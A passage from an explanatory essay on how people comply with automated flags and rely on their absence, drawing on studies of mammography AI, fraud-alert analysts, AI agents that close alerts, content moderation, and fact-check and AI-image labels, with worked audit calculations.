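Both studies used simple marks or alerts. Research on current AI tools suggests a similar effect but often doesn't show how readers would have judged the same cases without AI. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (2026), readers went along with 70% of the AI's misses, though they might have missed some of the same abnormalities alone. Overall, the AI raised a standard measure of accuracy from 69% to 90%. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) recorded radiography judgments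 before and after AI feedback. Accuracy rose by 13 percentage points where the AI was right and fell by 5 where it was wrong, or by 10 among students. The declines combine false alarms with misses, so the harm from silence alone is unknown.

In *MDEF-AI*, a theoretical paper on medical AI, Karraz and Shahin (2026) call the problem "AI Omission Trust," meaning that clinicians take the absence of an alert as reassurance regardless of the system's miss rate. They argue that one common remedy for over-reliance, making people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's advice, fails here because there is no moment at which to ask for the judgment when the AI stays silent. A hospital could ask for one on every case before showing any AI result, though this would take time. Asking may not be enough, since the readers in Alberdi and colleagues' study had already been told to look at the films in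 the normal way before looking at the tool's marks.

### Random audits

People don't easily learn from experience how often a system misses things, so an organization that wants to know how much a system's silence means has to measure the miss rate. The tool in Alberdi and colleagues' study missed two-thirds of the cancers, roughly twice the share in the earlier trial. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire afterward, four thought the share was unchanged, and five found the tool's marks more useful than before because there were fewer distracting ones.

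The direct way is to draw unflagged cases at random and have someone examine them closely. Misses are rare, so this takes a large sample. In the 10,000-payment example, 10 of the 9,415 unflagged payments are bad. A random sample of 940 contains one of them on average. Each bad payment has about a 90% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that all ten escape is

$$\left(1-\frac{940}{9415}\right)^{10} \approx 0.35$$

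More than a third of such audits would find nothing. (A common shortcut that ignores the size of the pool gives 37%.) The last column of the table shows the largest miss share (the share of unflagged payments that are bad) consistent with a clean sample at the usual 95% level.

| Payments audited | Bad payments found, on average | Chance of finding none | Miss share after a clean sample |
|---|---|---|---|
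| 300 | 0.3 | 72% | below about 1% |
| 940 | 1.0 | 35% | below about 0.3% |
| 2,400 | 2.5 | 5% | below about 0.1% |

In the example, 1% of all payments are bad, so a detector that flagged payments at random would leave a miss share of 1%. A clean sample of 300, which suggests a miss share below 1%, is therefore only just enough to show that an unflagged payment is less likely to be bad than the average payment. If the miss share were 1%, the detector would miss about 94 of the 100 bad payments and catch about 6.

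Auditors can do better by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where misses are more likely. Suppose the 1,000 highest-scoring unflagged payments contain 7 of the 10 bad ones. An audit that takes 470 payments from that group and 470 from the rest will find between three and four bad payments on average, and none only 1% of the time. The auditors must then weight the results by group size, or they will greatly overstate the miss share. They also can't skip the low scores altogether, because the detector's worst mistakes may be there.

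Auditors should draw their sample from the list of all payments, because the detector's own log leaves out any payment it skipped. They can also miss bad cases themselves, especially if they know that the system passed everything in front of them. Mixing in some flagged cases, without telling the auditors which ones were flagged, guards against this.

Poor methods of judging answers can mislead as much as small samples. In a pilot of 16 cases, Fadurudeen found no false reassurance from the assistant instructed to disclose its blind spot, but the later rate was 45%. At that rate, 16 cases in a row without false reassurance would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tries, so the small sample can't fully explain the pilot result. Fadurudeen later abandoned the study's automated text search, which caught only 4 of the 57 false reassurances that a person found by reading the answers.

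### Planted errors

An organization can also create misses on purpose. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes secretly adding mistakes to an AI system's output to see whether its users notice, much as companies send employees fake scam emails. In its medical example, an AI system drafts doctors' replies to patients, and about one draft in a thousand contains a deliberate medical error. If a doctor tries to send that draft, the software blocks the email and warns the doctor. The paper uses "over-reliance" to mean following any AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone, which is broader than Meyer's term. To test reliance in the narrow sense, an organization would remove the flag from a case it knows to be bad and see whether the person still catches it.

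Such a test measures the person's performance. To measure the detector's, the organization can feed it known bad cases and count how many it flags. This also works where nobody reviews unflagged cases, since it shows whether any later step catches the bad ones. Either way, the planted cases are ones that somebody already knows how to recognize as bad, so the detector may still miss real cases of a kind nobody has thought to plant.

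Hunter and colleagues warn that drills could make staff anxious or teach them to reject good advice. They recommend that organizations assess the danger beforehand, let doctors suspend drills in an emergency, and check afterward that no planted error did harm. In settings such as nuclear command, they would allow drills only in a separate training environment. It is still unclear whether drills reduce over-reliance. Their paper outlines a randomized trial with about 150 medical students but reports no results.

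### Late outcomes

Some misses come to light by themselves, as when a customer disputes a payment or a woman with a clear mammogram develops cancer before her next screening. In the trial that preceded Alberdi and colleagues' study, 20 of the 60 cancers appeared between screenings in this way. Such late outcomes take little effort to collect and cover every kind of silence, including cases that the system never checked.

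Outcomes such as customer disputes arrive slowly and undercount the system's misses. If customers notice only 6 of the 10 missed frauds, the bank will count the other 4 as good payments and overestimate the negative predictive value (NPV). Blocking flagged payments also distorts the record, because the bank never sees whether they would have turned out to be fraudulent or legitimate. Late outcomes are most useful for spotting change, such as a sudden rise in disputes over unflagged payments.

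Using late outcomes to check an AI system also requires a record of what the system did. Karraz and Shahin point out that when a system misses a disease and the doctor then misses it too, the incident report shows only the doctor's mistake. A hospital could trace the error to the system only if it had logged, for every patient, whether the system ran, what score it gave and whether it withheld anything.

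## Fraud detection: analysts, customers and the payments nobody reviews

Fraud software scores every payment, and the score determines whether a person reviews it. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes this process at a large online retailer, where scores ran from 0 to 1,000. The software approved payments that scored under 500 (82.1% of the total) and declined those above 617 (3.2%). Fraud analysts reviewed the payments in between, along with some that the retailer's own rules flagged.

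A bank can also check with the customer. If someone tries to send money to a suspicious account, the bank's app may show a scam warning, or the bank may hold the payment while an employee calls the customer.

Only an analyst who opens an alert or a customer who reads a warning can comply with a flag. When the software declines a payment by itself, nobody has a choice to make. The bank relies on silence when it lets unflagged payments through without review. Customers rely on it when they don't check who they are paying because they got no warning.

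### Analysts and false alerts

Most alerts that reach analysts are false. Roughly 70% to 95% of money-laundering alerts are false, according to a paper from Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks. Between 2% and 10% of alerts lead the bank to file a report with the authorities, and police can make immediate use of fewer than a tenth of those reports. A thousand alerts therefore produce 20 to 100 reports, of which at most about ten are immediately useful. These figures are rough because, according to the paper, the data are hard to collate. A report also records only a suspicion, so the share of alerts that lead to one is not the share that are correct (the PPV).

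Other sources report similar figures. In a test in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), conventional monitoring rules caught 78% of the truly suspicious cases, but only 18% of the cases they flagged were suspicious. Of the payments the online retailer sent to its analysts, 15% were fraudulent, almost exactly the PPV in the 10,000-payment example.

Two experiments, both with the same three professional fraud analysts, compared decisions on real payments from the retailer's review queue with and without the model's score on the screen. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) used a sample in which half of the payments were fraudulent. Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the true fraud rate of 15% and let analysts escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they could at work.

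| | 50% fraud, no score | 50% fraud, score shown | 15% fraud, no score | 15% fraud, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 51% | 77% | 82% |
| Frauds caught | 36% | 25% | 49% | 49% |
| Honest payments declined | 16% | 20% | 19% | 12% |
| Time per payment | 60 s | 45 s | 79 s | 51 s |

The score made analysts faster in both experiments, but less accurate in one and more accurate in the other. The unrealistic sample may explain part of the difference. Analysts who were used to a queue with 15% fraud declined only about a quarter of the payments when half were fraudulent. A score also can't help much within a narrow band where all the model's predictions are uncertain. In the more realistic experiment, the score mainly led analysts to decline fewer honest payments and escalate less often (2.2% of payments instead of 5.9%), and they caught no more fraud.

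Approving most flagged payments might look like the cry-wolf effect. The costs suggest otherwise. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated that letting a fraud through costs the retailer three times the value of the payment, while declining an honest one costs 0.8 times its value, because the customer may give up on the purchase or the shop. In Meyer and Kuchar's formula, these costs and a PPV of 15% give this bar for declining a flagged payment:

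$$\frac{0.8}{3} \times \frac{1-0.15}{0.15} \approx 1.5$$

An analyst should therefore decline a payment once the evidence is about 1.5 times as likely to come from a fraud as from an honest payment. Under the standard bell-curve model, the analysts' error rates imply that they declined at a ratio of about 1.5 without the score and 2.0 with it. These estimates are imprecise because each condition had only about 75 frauds, but they give no sign that false alerts had led the analysts to ignore the queue. The analysts' weakness was in telling frauds from honest payments.

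In Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment, explanations of the score slowed analysts down without measurably improving anything. Explanations built from random features did about as well as real ones, but analysts felt more confident in their decisions when they had real explanations.

With three analysts, neither experiment provides much evidence about analysts in general. In both, the analysts always saw the plain data in an earlier stage than the score, so practice could account for some of the extra speed. Every payment came from the review queue, so it had already been flagged. The experiments therefore measure what a score adds to an alert. We can't tell from them how the analysts would have judged the same payments if no system had picked them out, or how they would treat unflagged ones.

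### Customers who pay despite a warning

In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, the victim sends the money, for example to a fake seller or to someone posing as the bank. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most victims. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, reports that customers may ignore warnings or refuse to believe they are being scammed. Staff sometimes spend hours on several calls with one customer, who may still want to pay. Research on victims from the British consumer group Which? also describes how hard it is to lift "the spell of the scam" while the fraudster is at work.

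It is unclear how many people pay despite a warning. Firms may refuse to refund a customer who took too little care, for example by ignoring a warning, and they refuse about 4% of claims for this reason. But some firms find the standard hard to apply, so the share of victims who ignored a warning could be much higher. *Banks' scam warnings failing to stop their customers taking risks*, an article on the financial news site Finextra, covers a vendor's survey of 2,000 British adults in which only a third said they read their bank's fraud warnings before paying.

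Clicking through a warning is reasonable for most payments. According to Frontier Economics, scams took £116 of every £1 million sent through Faster Payments, Britain's instant transfer system, in the year after the refund rule began. A warning on every transfer would be right for about £1 in every £8,600. It would appear whether or not the payment looked suspicious, so it isn't a flag. Even a detector as good as the one in the 10,000-payment example would be right for only about £1 in every £480 it flagged.

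Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025) therefore recommends warning customers only about risky payments. It argues that constant warnings tire people and teach them to click through by habit, though its evidence for this comes mostly from other fields. Targeting raises the PPV of a warning, but on the numbers above, nearly all warnings would still be false.

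The best trial evidence suggests that the design of the screen matters more than targeting warnings at risky payments. *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) reports a trial in which 8,958 British adults made three payments in a mock banking app, one of which was a scam. The control group saw warnings like those that banks already used. Warnings that stressed the possible loss and what other people do cut the share who fell for the scam by 18%, but the effect faded if the scam came third. Warnings shown mainly for risky payments, combined with prominent buttons to cancel or postpone, cut that share by 81%. The paper attributes most of the gain to the buttons.

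The control group saw ordinary warnings and no group went without them, so the 81% measures an improvement on ordinary warnings. Participants also had no fraudster on the phone telling them what to press. The result still matters for compliance, because a warning with only a "continue" button gives a doubtful customer no easy way to act on it.

Refunds could in theory weaken compliance. If the bank will bear the loss, customers lose less money by ignoring a warning, but abandoning a legitimate payment is as inconvenient as before. Some payment firms told Frontier Economics they feared this would happen. The evaluation found no evidence that customers had become less careful, and in a January 2025 survey only 24% of consumers knew about the refund policy.

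### Customers who see no warning

When a bank targets its warnings at suspicious payments, customers have a reason to take the absence of a warning as a sign of safety. That could be a mistake for small purchases. Frontier Economics reports that scams involving single, low-value payments are especially hard to spot. One firm called prevention of these scams "almost non-existent," because alerts on small payments would overwhelm its staff or annoy honest customers. Someone who gets no warning before buying trainers from a stranger online therefore has little extra reason to trust the seller.

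Large payments also get through. One big bank told Frontier Economics that it detected 53% of attempted scams by value before the money left, so it stayed silent on the other 47%. Another firm increased its weekly fraud alerts by 207% and reported preventing 193% more fraud by value. On average, the extra alerts prevented nearly as much fraud as the old ones, which suggests that the earlier threshold had left a lot of fraud unflagged. But scam attempts may have risen over that period, which would make the new alerts look more effective than they were.

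Akesson and colleagues' trial can't show how much customers rely on the absence of a warning, because the app never missed a scam. One version warned only about scams, and the other also warned about some honest payments.

A bank can replace an ambiguous silence with an explicit message. One British bank added a line to its app's home screen that tells customers whether the bank is calling them at that moment, so they can check whether a caller is impersonating the bank. Together with new detection rules, this cut reports of such scams by more than 70%.

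### Why the truth comes back unevenly

To estimate the PPV and the NPV, a bank needs to find out which payments were fraudulent, and how long that takes varies widely. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) found that a working system blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, though most were blocked within a week to ten days. Scams take much longer to come to light. Six months after the payment, firms had heard about roughly 80% of the scam losses that eventually surfaced, according to Frontier Economics, and many investment scams take 18 months or more to surface.

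*On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes that some frauds never surface, partly because some customers rarely read their statements. In a survey of British scam victims, only 51% had tried to get their money back. Honest payments produce no report. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) explains that banks mostly count a payment as honest once a fixed waiting period has passed without a complaint.

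Late reports inflate the NPV, as missing ones do. In the 10,000-payment example, a bank that learned of missed frauds at the card system's pace would know about 3 of the 10 after a day. It would calculate that one in 3,100 unflagged payments was fraudulent, when the true figure is one in 940.

Delays in reporting can even reverse an apparent trend. Claims for domestic consumer scams over Faster Payments rose by 20% in Britain in 2025, but part of the rise came from older scams. Frontier Economics dated each scam by when the customer paid, counted only those reported within six months, and found that monthly losses had fallen by 21% since before the refund rule.

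The bank also rarely learns whether a payment it blocked was honest, and this distorts the PPV. Suppose analysts review the 585 alerts as they did in Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment when shown the score, catching 49% of the frauds and declining 12% of the honest payments. They decline 44 frauds and 59 honest payments. If the bank counts every declined payment as fraud, it records 103 frauds and a PPV of 18%. That is close to the true 15%, but more than half of the recorded frauds are honest payments.

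Victims then report the 46 frauds that analysts approved, which raises the bank's fraud count to 149 and its estimated PPV to 25%. The 59 legitimate payments that analysts wrongly judged fraudulent remain undiscovered and stay in the count. The reports make the estimate less accurate because they correct only one kind of error.

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) shows that estimates are merely out of date if the delay in learning outcomes is unrelated to the system's decision and to whether the payment was fraudulent. If either one affects which outcomes the bank sees, the estimates are biased, and in fraud detection both do. A bank can correct the NPV by auditing a random sample of unflagged payments, and it could correct the PPV by calling a random sample of the customers whose payments it declined.

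### AI agents that close alerts

Banks have started giving AI agents some of the analysts' work. Crosman (2026), in *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*, reports that a bank in Omaha says its agents halve the time it takes to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts. An agent that hands its research to an analyst is giving advice about a flagged payment. If the agent can close an alert before any analyst sees it, it acts as a second alarm after the first, and for analysts each alert it closes is the same as a payment that was never flagged.

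Suppose an agent reviews the 585 alerts in the example and closes 400 of the 495 false ones and 9 of the 90 true ones.

| | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that reach analysts | 585 | 176 |
| Frauds among them | 90 | 81 |
| PPV for the analyst | 15% | 46% |
| Frauds that no analyst sees | 10 | 19 |
| NPV, counting closed alerts as unflagged | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The analysts' queue shrinks by 70%, and nearly half of what remains is fraud. With the retailer's costs, the bar for declining falls from 1.5 to about 0.3, so an analyst should decline a payment unless the evidence favors an honest customer by more than three to one. That assumes the analyst has evidence the agent didn't use. If the agent has already used a suspicious detail from the payment record, the analyst shouldn't count it again.

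Missed frauds nearly double, but the real loss is probably smaller because analysts would not have caught all nine frauds that the agent closed. At the 49% rate from the experiment, they would catch 44 of the 90 frauds without the agent and 40 of the 81 with it. If the shorter queue raised their rate to 54%, they would catch about 44 with the agent too. The bank might even catch more frauds with the agent if it has too few analysts. A team that could open only 300 of the 585 alerts, in no particular order, would see about 46 frauds, but with the agent it could open every remaining alert and see 81.

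Closing alerts can also be cheaper than reviewing them. At $5 per review, the agent saves $2,045. Even if analysts would have caught all nine frauds, closing the alerts saves money overall as long as the average missed fraud costs less than $227. For larger frauds, the bank would need a more accurate agent or better analysts.

These results depend on how good the agent is. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, a language model working only from the alert scored 0.41 on F1, a measure that combines precision (the PPV) with the share of suspicious cases caught. Conventional machine-learning models did better. Letting the language model retrieve evidence raised its score to 0.59, and the full system reached 0.62. The agent in the example would score 0.61, about as good as the best system in that test, although the share of true alerts may differ between the example and the test.

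The overall NPV barely changes when the agent is introduced, so it doesn't show that the new risk is in the closed alerts. Of the 409 closed alerts, 9 (2.2%) are frauds. A closed alert is about 20 times as likely to be fraudulent as a payment that the first detector never flagged, and twice as likely as a payment picked at random. A bank that records closed alerts and unflagged payments together as "no action" can't see this difference. If it audits them separately, it can learn a lot from a small sample. A random sample of 100 of the 409 closed alerts would contain about two frauds on average, with only an 8% chance of containing none. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes basing the decision to automate on fresh audit evidence like this and on the analysts' workload.

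Closed alerts also leave a record that unflagged payments don't. The lawyers Gilfix and Gicqueau argue in *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk* that documented alerts and review decisions may affect lawsuits over what a bank knew before it released a suspicious payment. If an elderly customer loses their savings in one of the nine frauds whose alerts the agent closed, the log will show that the bank's software had flagged the payment.

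## Content moderation: who reads the flag and who reads its absence

A social media platform's decision about a post reaches three audiences, whereas a bank's flag on a payment goes to one analyst or one customer. A moderator may see the post in a queue of suspicious ones, the author finds out whether it stays up, and readers see either a warning label or nothing. Compliance and reliance look different for each audience.

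| Audience | Compliance | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator | Removing or restricting a post because it was flagged | Checking unflagged posts less carefully, or not at all |
| Author | Changing what they post after a removal or warning | Taking a post that stays up as permission to post more like it |
| Reader | Believing or sharing a labeled post less | Dropping their own doubts about a post because it has no label |

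The term "compliance" doesn't fit when software removes a post by itself, because nobody can comply, just as when software declines a payment. The author gets a message but can apply it only to later posts. Readers can still rely on the system, since anyone who believes the platform deletes false posts has a reason to trust those that remain.

### Moderators and flagged posts

Volunteer moderators on Wikipedia can use RCFilters, a tool that marks edits an algorithm classifies as suspicious. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (2020) found that a flag made moderators more likely to undo an edit, especially if an established editor had made it. Moderators often treat a missing account or profile page as a sign of trouble, so they can overlook bad edits by people who seem trustworthy. Flags drew their attention to those edits. Other editors were also less likely to reverse a moderator's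 decision if the edit had a flag. Either the flags were mostly right, or those editors were complying with them too.

Like the mammogram experiments that lacked an unaided condition, the study can't show whether moderators undo fewer unflagged edits than they would without the tool.

Moderators who work from a queue of flagged posts don't see the unflagged ones, which the platform leaves alone as a matter of policy. The exception is a post that a user has reported but the software hasn't flagged. A moderator could take the missing flag as a sign that the post is fine, but experiments on this seem to be lacking.

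Moderators also disagree about what breaks the rules, so one may think a flag is right while another thinks it is wrong. *Venire* (Koshy, 2024) describes a system that uses a model trained on a community's moderation logs to flag the cases on which moderators are most likely to disagree, so that several of them can review each one. Moderators who tried it on real cases resolved difficult ones more confidently, though that doesn't show that their decisions were better. When the system doesn't flag a post, the model predicts that moderators will agree about it, but they may agree that it breaks the rules.

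### How often flags and silence are right

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) provides figures for both flags and silence on Bluesky, a social network moderated by people and AI. Two authors judged each post independently, and a third settled disagreements. They rated 83.7% of the posts Bluesky had moderated as unsafe, compared with 2.7% of a random sample of posts. If the random sample contained no moderated posts, Bluesky's positive predictive value is about 84% and its negative predictive value about 97%.

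Bluesky could have those figures and still miss most unsafe posts. If it moderates 100 of every 10,000 posts, it catches 84 unsafe posts and leaves up about 267, so it finds only about a quarter of the unsafe posts. If it moderates 500, it finds about 62%.

The paper also tests AI moderators that read both text and images. Such a model could score every post, so unflagged posts would no longer include ones that had never been examined.

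Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The Act itself doesn't specify how to calculate them. A platform could, for example, count the automated removals that it reversed after a complaint. That figure would include only the false alarms that users successfully contested. Suppose 163 of every 1,000 removals are wrong, as in the Bluesky sample, and a quarter of the affected users complain and win. The platform would report an error rate of about 4% when the true rate is 16%. It would also count no misses, because users don't complain when their own posts are left up. Finding misses would take a random audit of the posts that weren't removed.

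### Authors whose posts come down or stay up

In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) studied 412 million Facebook comments. They compared comments scored just above and just below the threshold at which Facebook's software acted, since these should otherwise be similar. In threads of 20 comments or fewer, deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking. The effect of hiding a comment was small and could be due to chance.

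Rule-breaking also fell among other people in the thread. They had received no flag about their own comments, so this can't be compliance in Meyer's sense. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the deletion kept the conversation from derailing.

Comparing people whose comments were deleted with people whose comments stayed up can't separate compliance from reliance either. If the first group later broke fewer rules, they may have become more careful, or the second group may have taken the silence as permission. Unlike pilots and fraud analysts, some commenters want the system to fail. Someone spreading false claims can learn from its silence which wording gets past it.

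### The implied truth effect

A reader who sees warning labels on some false posts may conclude that unlabeled posts are true. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named and tested this effect with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect*. They argue that a missing label is ambiguous, because fact-checkers may have found nothing wrong with the headline or may never have checked it.

They model a reader who follows Bayes' rule and has beliefs about how likely the headline is to be true, how likely fact-checkers are to have checked it (c), and how likely they are to misjudge a headline they check (e). A true headline gets a warning only if fact-checkers check and misjudge it, so it stays unlabeled with probability 1 − ce. A false headline stays unlabeled with probability 1 − c(1 − e). The missing label therefore multiplies the odds that the headline is true by

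$$\frac{1-ce}{1-c(1-e)}$$

If nobody checks headlines, c is zero and the factor is 1, so a missing label is no evidence about whether a headline is true. If fact-checkers check some headlines and are right more often than not, the factor is above 1. Suppose half of all headlines are true and fact-checkers never err. If they check one headline in ten, an unlabeled headline has a 53% chance of being true. If they check three in four, the chance is 80%.

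One remedy in the model is to label true headlines as verified. An unlabeled headline is then one that nobody has checked, and the factor returns to 1 if fact-checkers choose headlines without regard to whether they are true. If they mostly pick suspicious ones, a missing label is still weak evidence of truth.

Study 1 tested the basic effect on 5,271 Americans, who rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false political headlines. Some saw no tags. For the others, six of the false headlines had the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers," which Facebook had introduced after the 2016 election. Participants who saw no tags rated 22.0% of false headlines as accurate. Those who saw tags rated 18.7% of the tagged false headlines and 22.9% of the untagged ones as accurate. They also rated 54.2% of true headlines, none of which had a tag, as accurate, compared with 53.0% in the group without tags.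 Both increases for untagged headlines were small but statistically clear. When asked about untagged headlines, 21.5% of participants said that fact-checkers had verified them.

Study 2 used a more noticeable warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. Its 1,568 participants, all willing to share political content, said whether they would consider sharing each of 32 headlines. Pennycook and colleagues told them that fact-checkers had checked 75% of the headlines and explained what a missing label could mean. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamps on 12 of the 16 true headlines. The table shows the proportion of headlines that participants would consider sharing.

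| Headline | No labels used | "FALSE" labels only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, labeled | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unlabeled | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unlabeled | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, labeled | – | – | 46.0% |

Adding "TRUE" labels eliminated the implied truth effect and slightly reversed it. The labels also cut the share of participants who thought unlabeled headlines had passed a check from 38.3% to 16.0%. But people became less willing to share true headlines that nobody had checked. The model doesn't predict this drop, and Pennycook and colleagues infer that people consider more than accuracy when deciding what to share.

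In both studies, compared with the group that saw no labels, the rise for unlabeled headlines (reliance) was about a third as large as the drop for labeled ones (compliance).

That reliance was not excessive by Meyer's standard. In Study 1, half of the false headlines had labels, which left 12 true and 6 false headlines unlabeled. A reader who knew this should have doubled the odds they gave each unlabeled headline of being true, but belief in these headlines rose by only about one percentage point. However, participants didn't know how many headlines fact-checkers had examined, and many may not have noticed the tags.

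### When labels could do more harm than good

Pennycook and colleagues warn that labels could increase overall belief in false news if they cover less than a third of it. This threshold comes from Study 2, where a "FALSE" label reduced willingness to share a false headline by 13.7 percentage points and the absence of a label increased it by 6.4 points. The two effects cancel out when about 32% of false headlines have labels.

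This calculation assumes that a missing label has the same effect however few headlines fact-checkers check. As Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge, the effect may be smaller if people believe that most headlines go unchecked. In their model, it shrinks enough that labeling doesn't raise average belief in false headlines, as long as readers know the true coverage. Suppose fact-checkers label 10% of false headlines and readers start with 50% belief in every headline. Readers who know the coverage will give unlabeled headlines a 53% chance of being true and labeled ones no chance, so their average belief in false headlines falls to 47%. Readers who overestimate the coverage and think that fact-checkers check half of all headlines will give unlabeled ones a 67% chance, so their average belief in false headlines rises to 60%.

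Readers have little to help them estimate how much content is checked, and the amount changes. According to *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025), Meta changed its policy in April 2025 to use outside fact-checkers only outside the United States, where it tested notes written by users instead. X also relies on user notes, but the public sees a note only if it earns a helpfulness score of at least 0.4, according to the University of Rochester. Below that score, the volunteers who rate notes can read the warning while everyone else sees an ordinary post. Labels can also lag behind verdicts. A leaked Facebook email from 2017, cited by Pennycook and colleagues, put the delay between a fact-checker's verdict and the label at more than three days.

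### Replications and other kinds of warning

Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, looked for the same effect in an experiment with 2,994 Americans in May 2017. Participants in the label conditions saw labels on four of six false headlines. Without labels, 29% of participants accepted a false headline as accurate. A "Disputed" tag reduced this to 19%, and a "Rated false" tag to 16%. Belief in untagged false headlines rose by 0.02 or 0.04 points on a four-point scale, depending on the tag, and neither rise was statistically significant. The two results agree, because Pennycook and colleagues had reported an effect of about 0.03 points on that scale, which Clayton and colleagues' experiment was too small to detect.

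Clayton and colleagues also tested a general warning about misleading articles, shown before any headlines. It lowered belief in true headlines by 0.12 points and in false ones by 0.08. The warning didn't single out any headlines, so it gave readers no way to direct their doubt at the false ones.

People comply with labels even when they distrust the source. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) reached that conclusion by pooling 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024) varied the source of the warning for 2,049 American users of Facebook or Twitter. Warnings from the platform, other users, fact-checkers and an AI tool all reduced trust in false posts. The AI tool's warnings worked slightly better than the rest, most clearly among people who distrusted news organizations.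 Every false post in Horne's labeled conditions had a warning, so no unlabeled post was false, and the experiment can't show what happens when an AI tool misses a false post.

AI fact-checks can also mislead readers about true posts. *ChatGPT fact-checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which a language model identified false headlines accurately but did not consistently help people tell true headlines from false ones.

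### Labels on AI-generated images

An "AI-generated" label describes how an image was made, not whether the post is false. Readers may still treat it as a warning, and assume that an unlabeled image is real. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested this on 877 German Instagram users. Each saw 12 posts, six with real photographs and six with images generated or altered by AI. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images were labeled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading."

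Both labels lowered belief that the pictured event had happened by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Belief in unlabeled images rose by 0.019, about a fifth as much. The rise was 0.024 for real photographs and 0.011 for unlabeled AI images, though the rise for AI images was not statistically significant. This suggests that the added belief in unlabeled images went mostly to real photographs, but the study was too small to confirm this.

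Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people in the EU and the United States 24 posts that combined true and false claims with AI-generated and human-made images in equal numbers. One group saw no labels, another saw a label on every AI image, and a third saw some misplaced labels. In both labeled groups, half of the labeled posts and half of the unlabeled posts made true claims. The label therefore gave no information about whether a claim was true, and the right response when judging claims was to ignore both its presence and its absence.

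When AI images were labeled, participants were better at rejecting false claims next to those images, but they also rejected more true claims next to them and believed more false claims next to human-made images. Overall, they became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Meyer's students in 2001 had also kept responding to warnings that carried no information. The researchers had to rewrite captions to get enough true claims with AI images, so the label may be a better guide to falsehood in a real feed than it was in the study.

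Participants also had little idea how often labels were missing. In the group that saw labeling errors, 72% said they had noticed unlabeled AI images, but so did 67% of the group in which every AI image had a label, though being asked may have prompted that answer. Someone spreading false claims can exploit this uncertainty by taking a screenshot of an AI image, which removes the attached data that some platforms use to identify it.

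Some people distrust unlabeled pictures instead. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real agency photograph or a matching AI-generated image. Many who saw the real photograph thought it was AI-generated. People who believed their picture was AI-generated rated the outlet lower and were about 10 percentage points less likely to want its newsletter, even when the photograph was real.

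A person looking at a convincing portrait may have little evidence to weigh against a label or its absence, whereas a pilot can listen to the engine when the ice warning is off. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study of 30 people, brain responses were the same for AI-generated and real faces but varied with the label. Mitrevska and colleagues see a case for labeling human-made pictures as well. Such labels would work like the "TRUE" stamps on headlines, and YouTube already marks some videos as "Captured with a camera."

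### Labels on AI-generated text

The evidence on text is mixed, even for compliance. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a representative sample of British adults judged an article less accurate when it had an AI label. The psychology news site PsyPost covers an experiment on political messages in which 92% of participants believed the label, but the label didn't change how persuasive or accurate they found the message. The Debrief describes an experiment with more than 400 participants in which AI labels made false science posts seem more credible and correct ones less credible.

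Fewer studies examine unlabeled text. Altay and Gilardi found that AI labels lowered people's trust in the labeled headlines, including true and human-written ones, but did not raise their trust in unlabeled headlines. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that people may respond differently to false text than to false images.

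## AI code review: many comments, and the code left without comment

Programmers usually propose a change to shared software as a pull request, a set of edited lines that a colleague reads before it joins the main code. An AI code reviewer also reads the pull request and comments on the lines where it finds problems. The programmer complies with the AI by changing the code it criticizes. The human reviewer, who has to approve the change, relies on the AI by skipping or skimming the lines without comments.

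### How an AI reviewer works

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the system that the internet infrastructure company runs on its own code:

1. Software removes files that it treats as noise, such as most automatically generated code.
2. The system starts several language models with different specialties, such as security, performance and documentation. A large or sensitive change gets the full team, while a change of ten lines or fewer normally gets one general reviewer.
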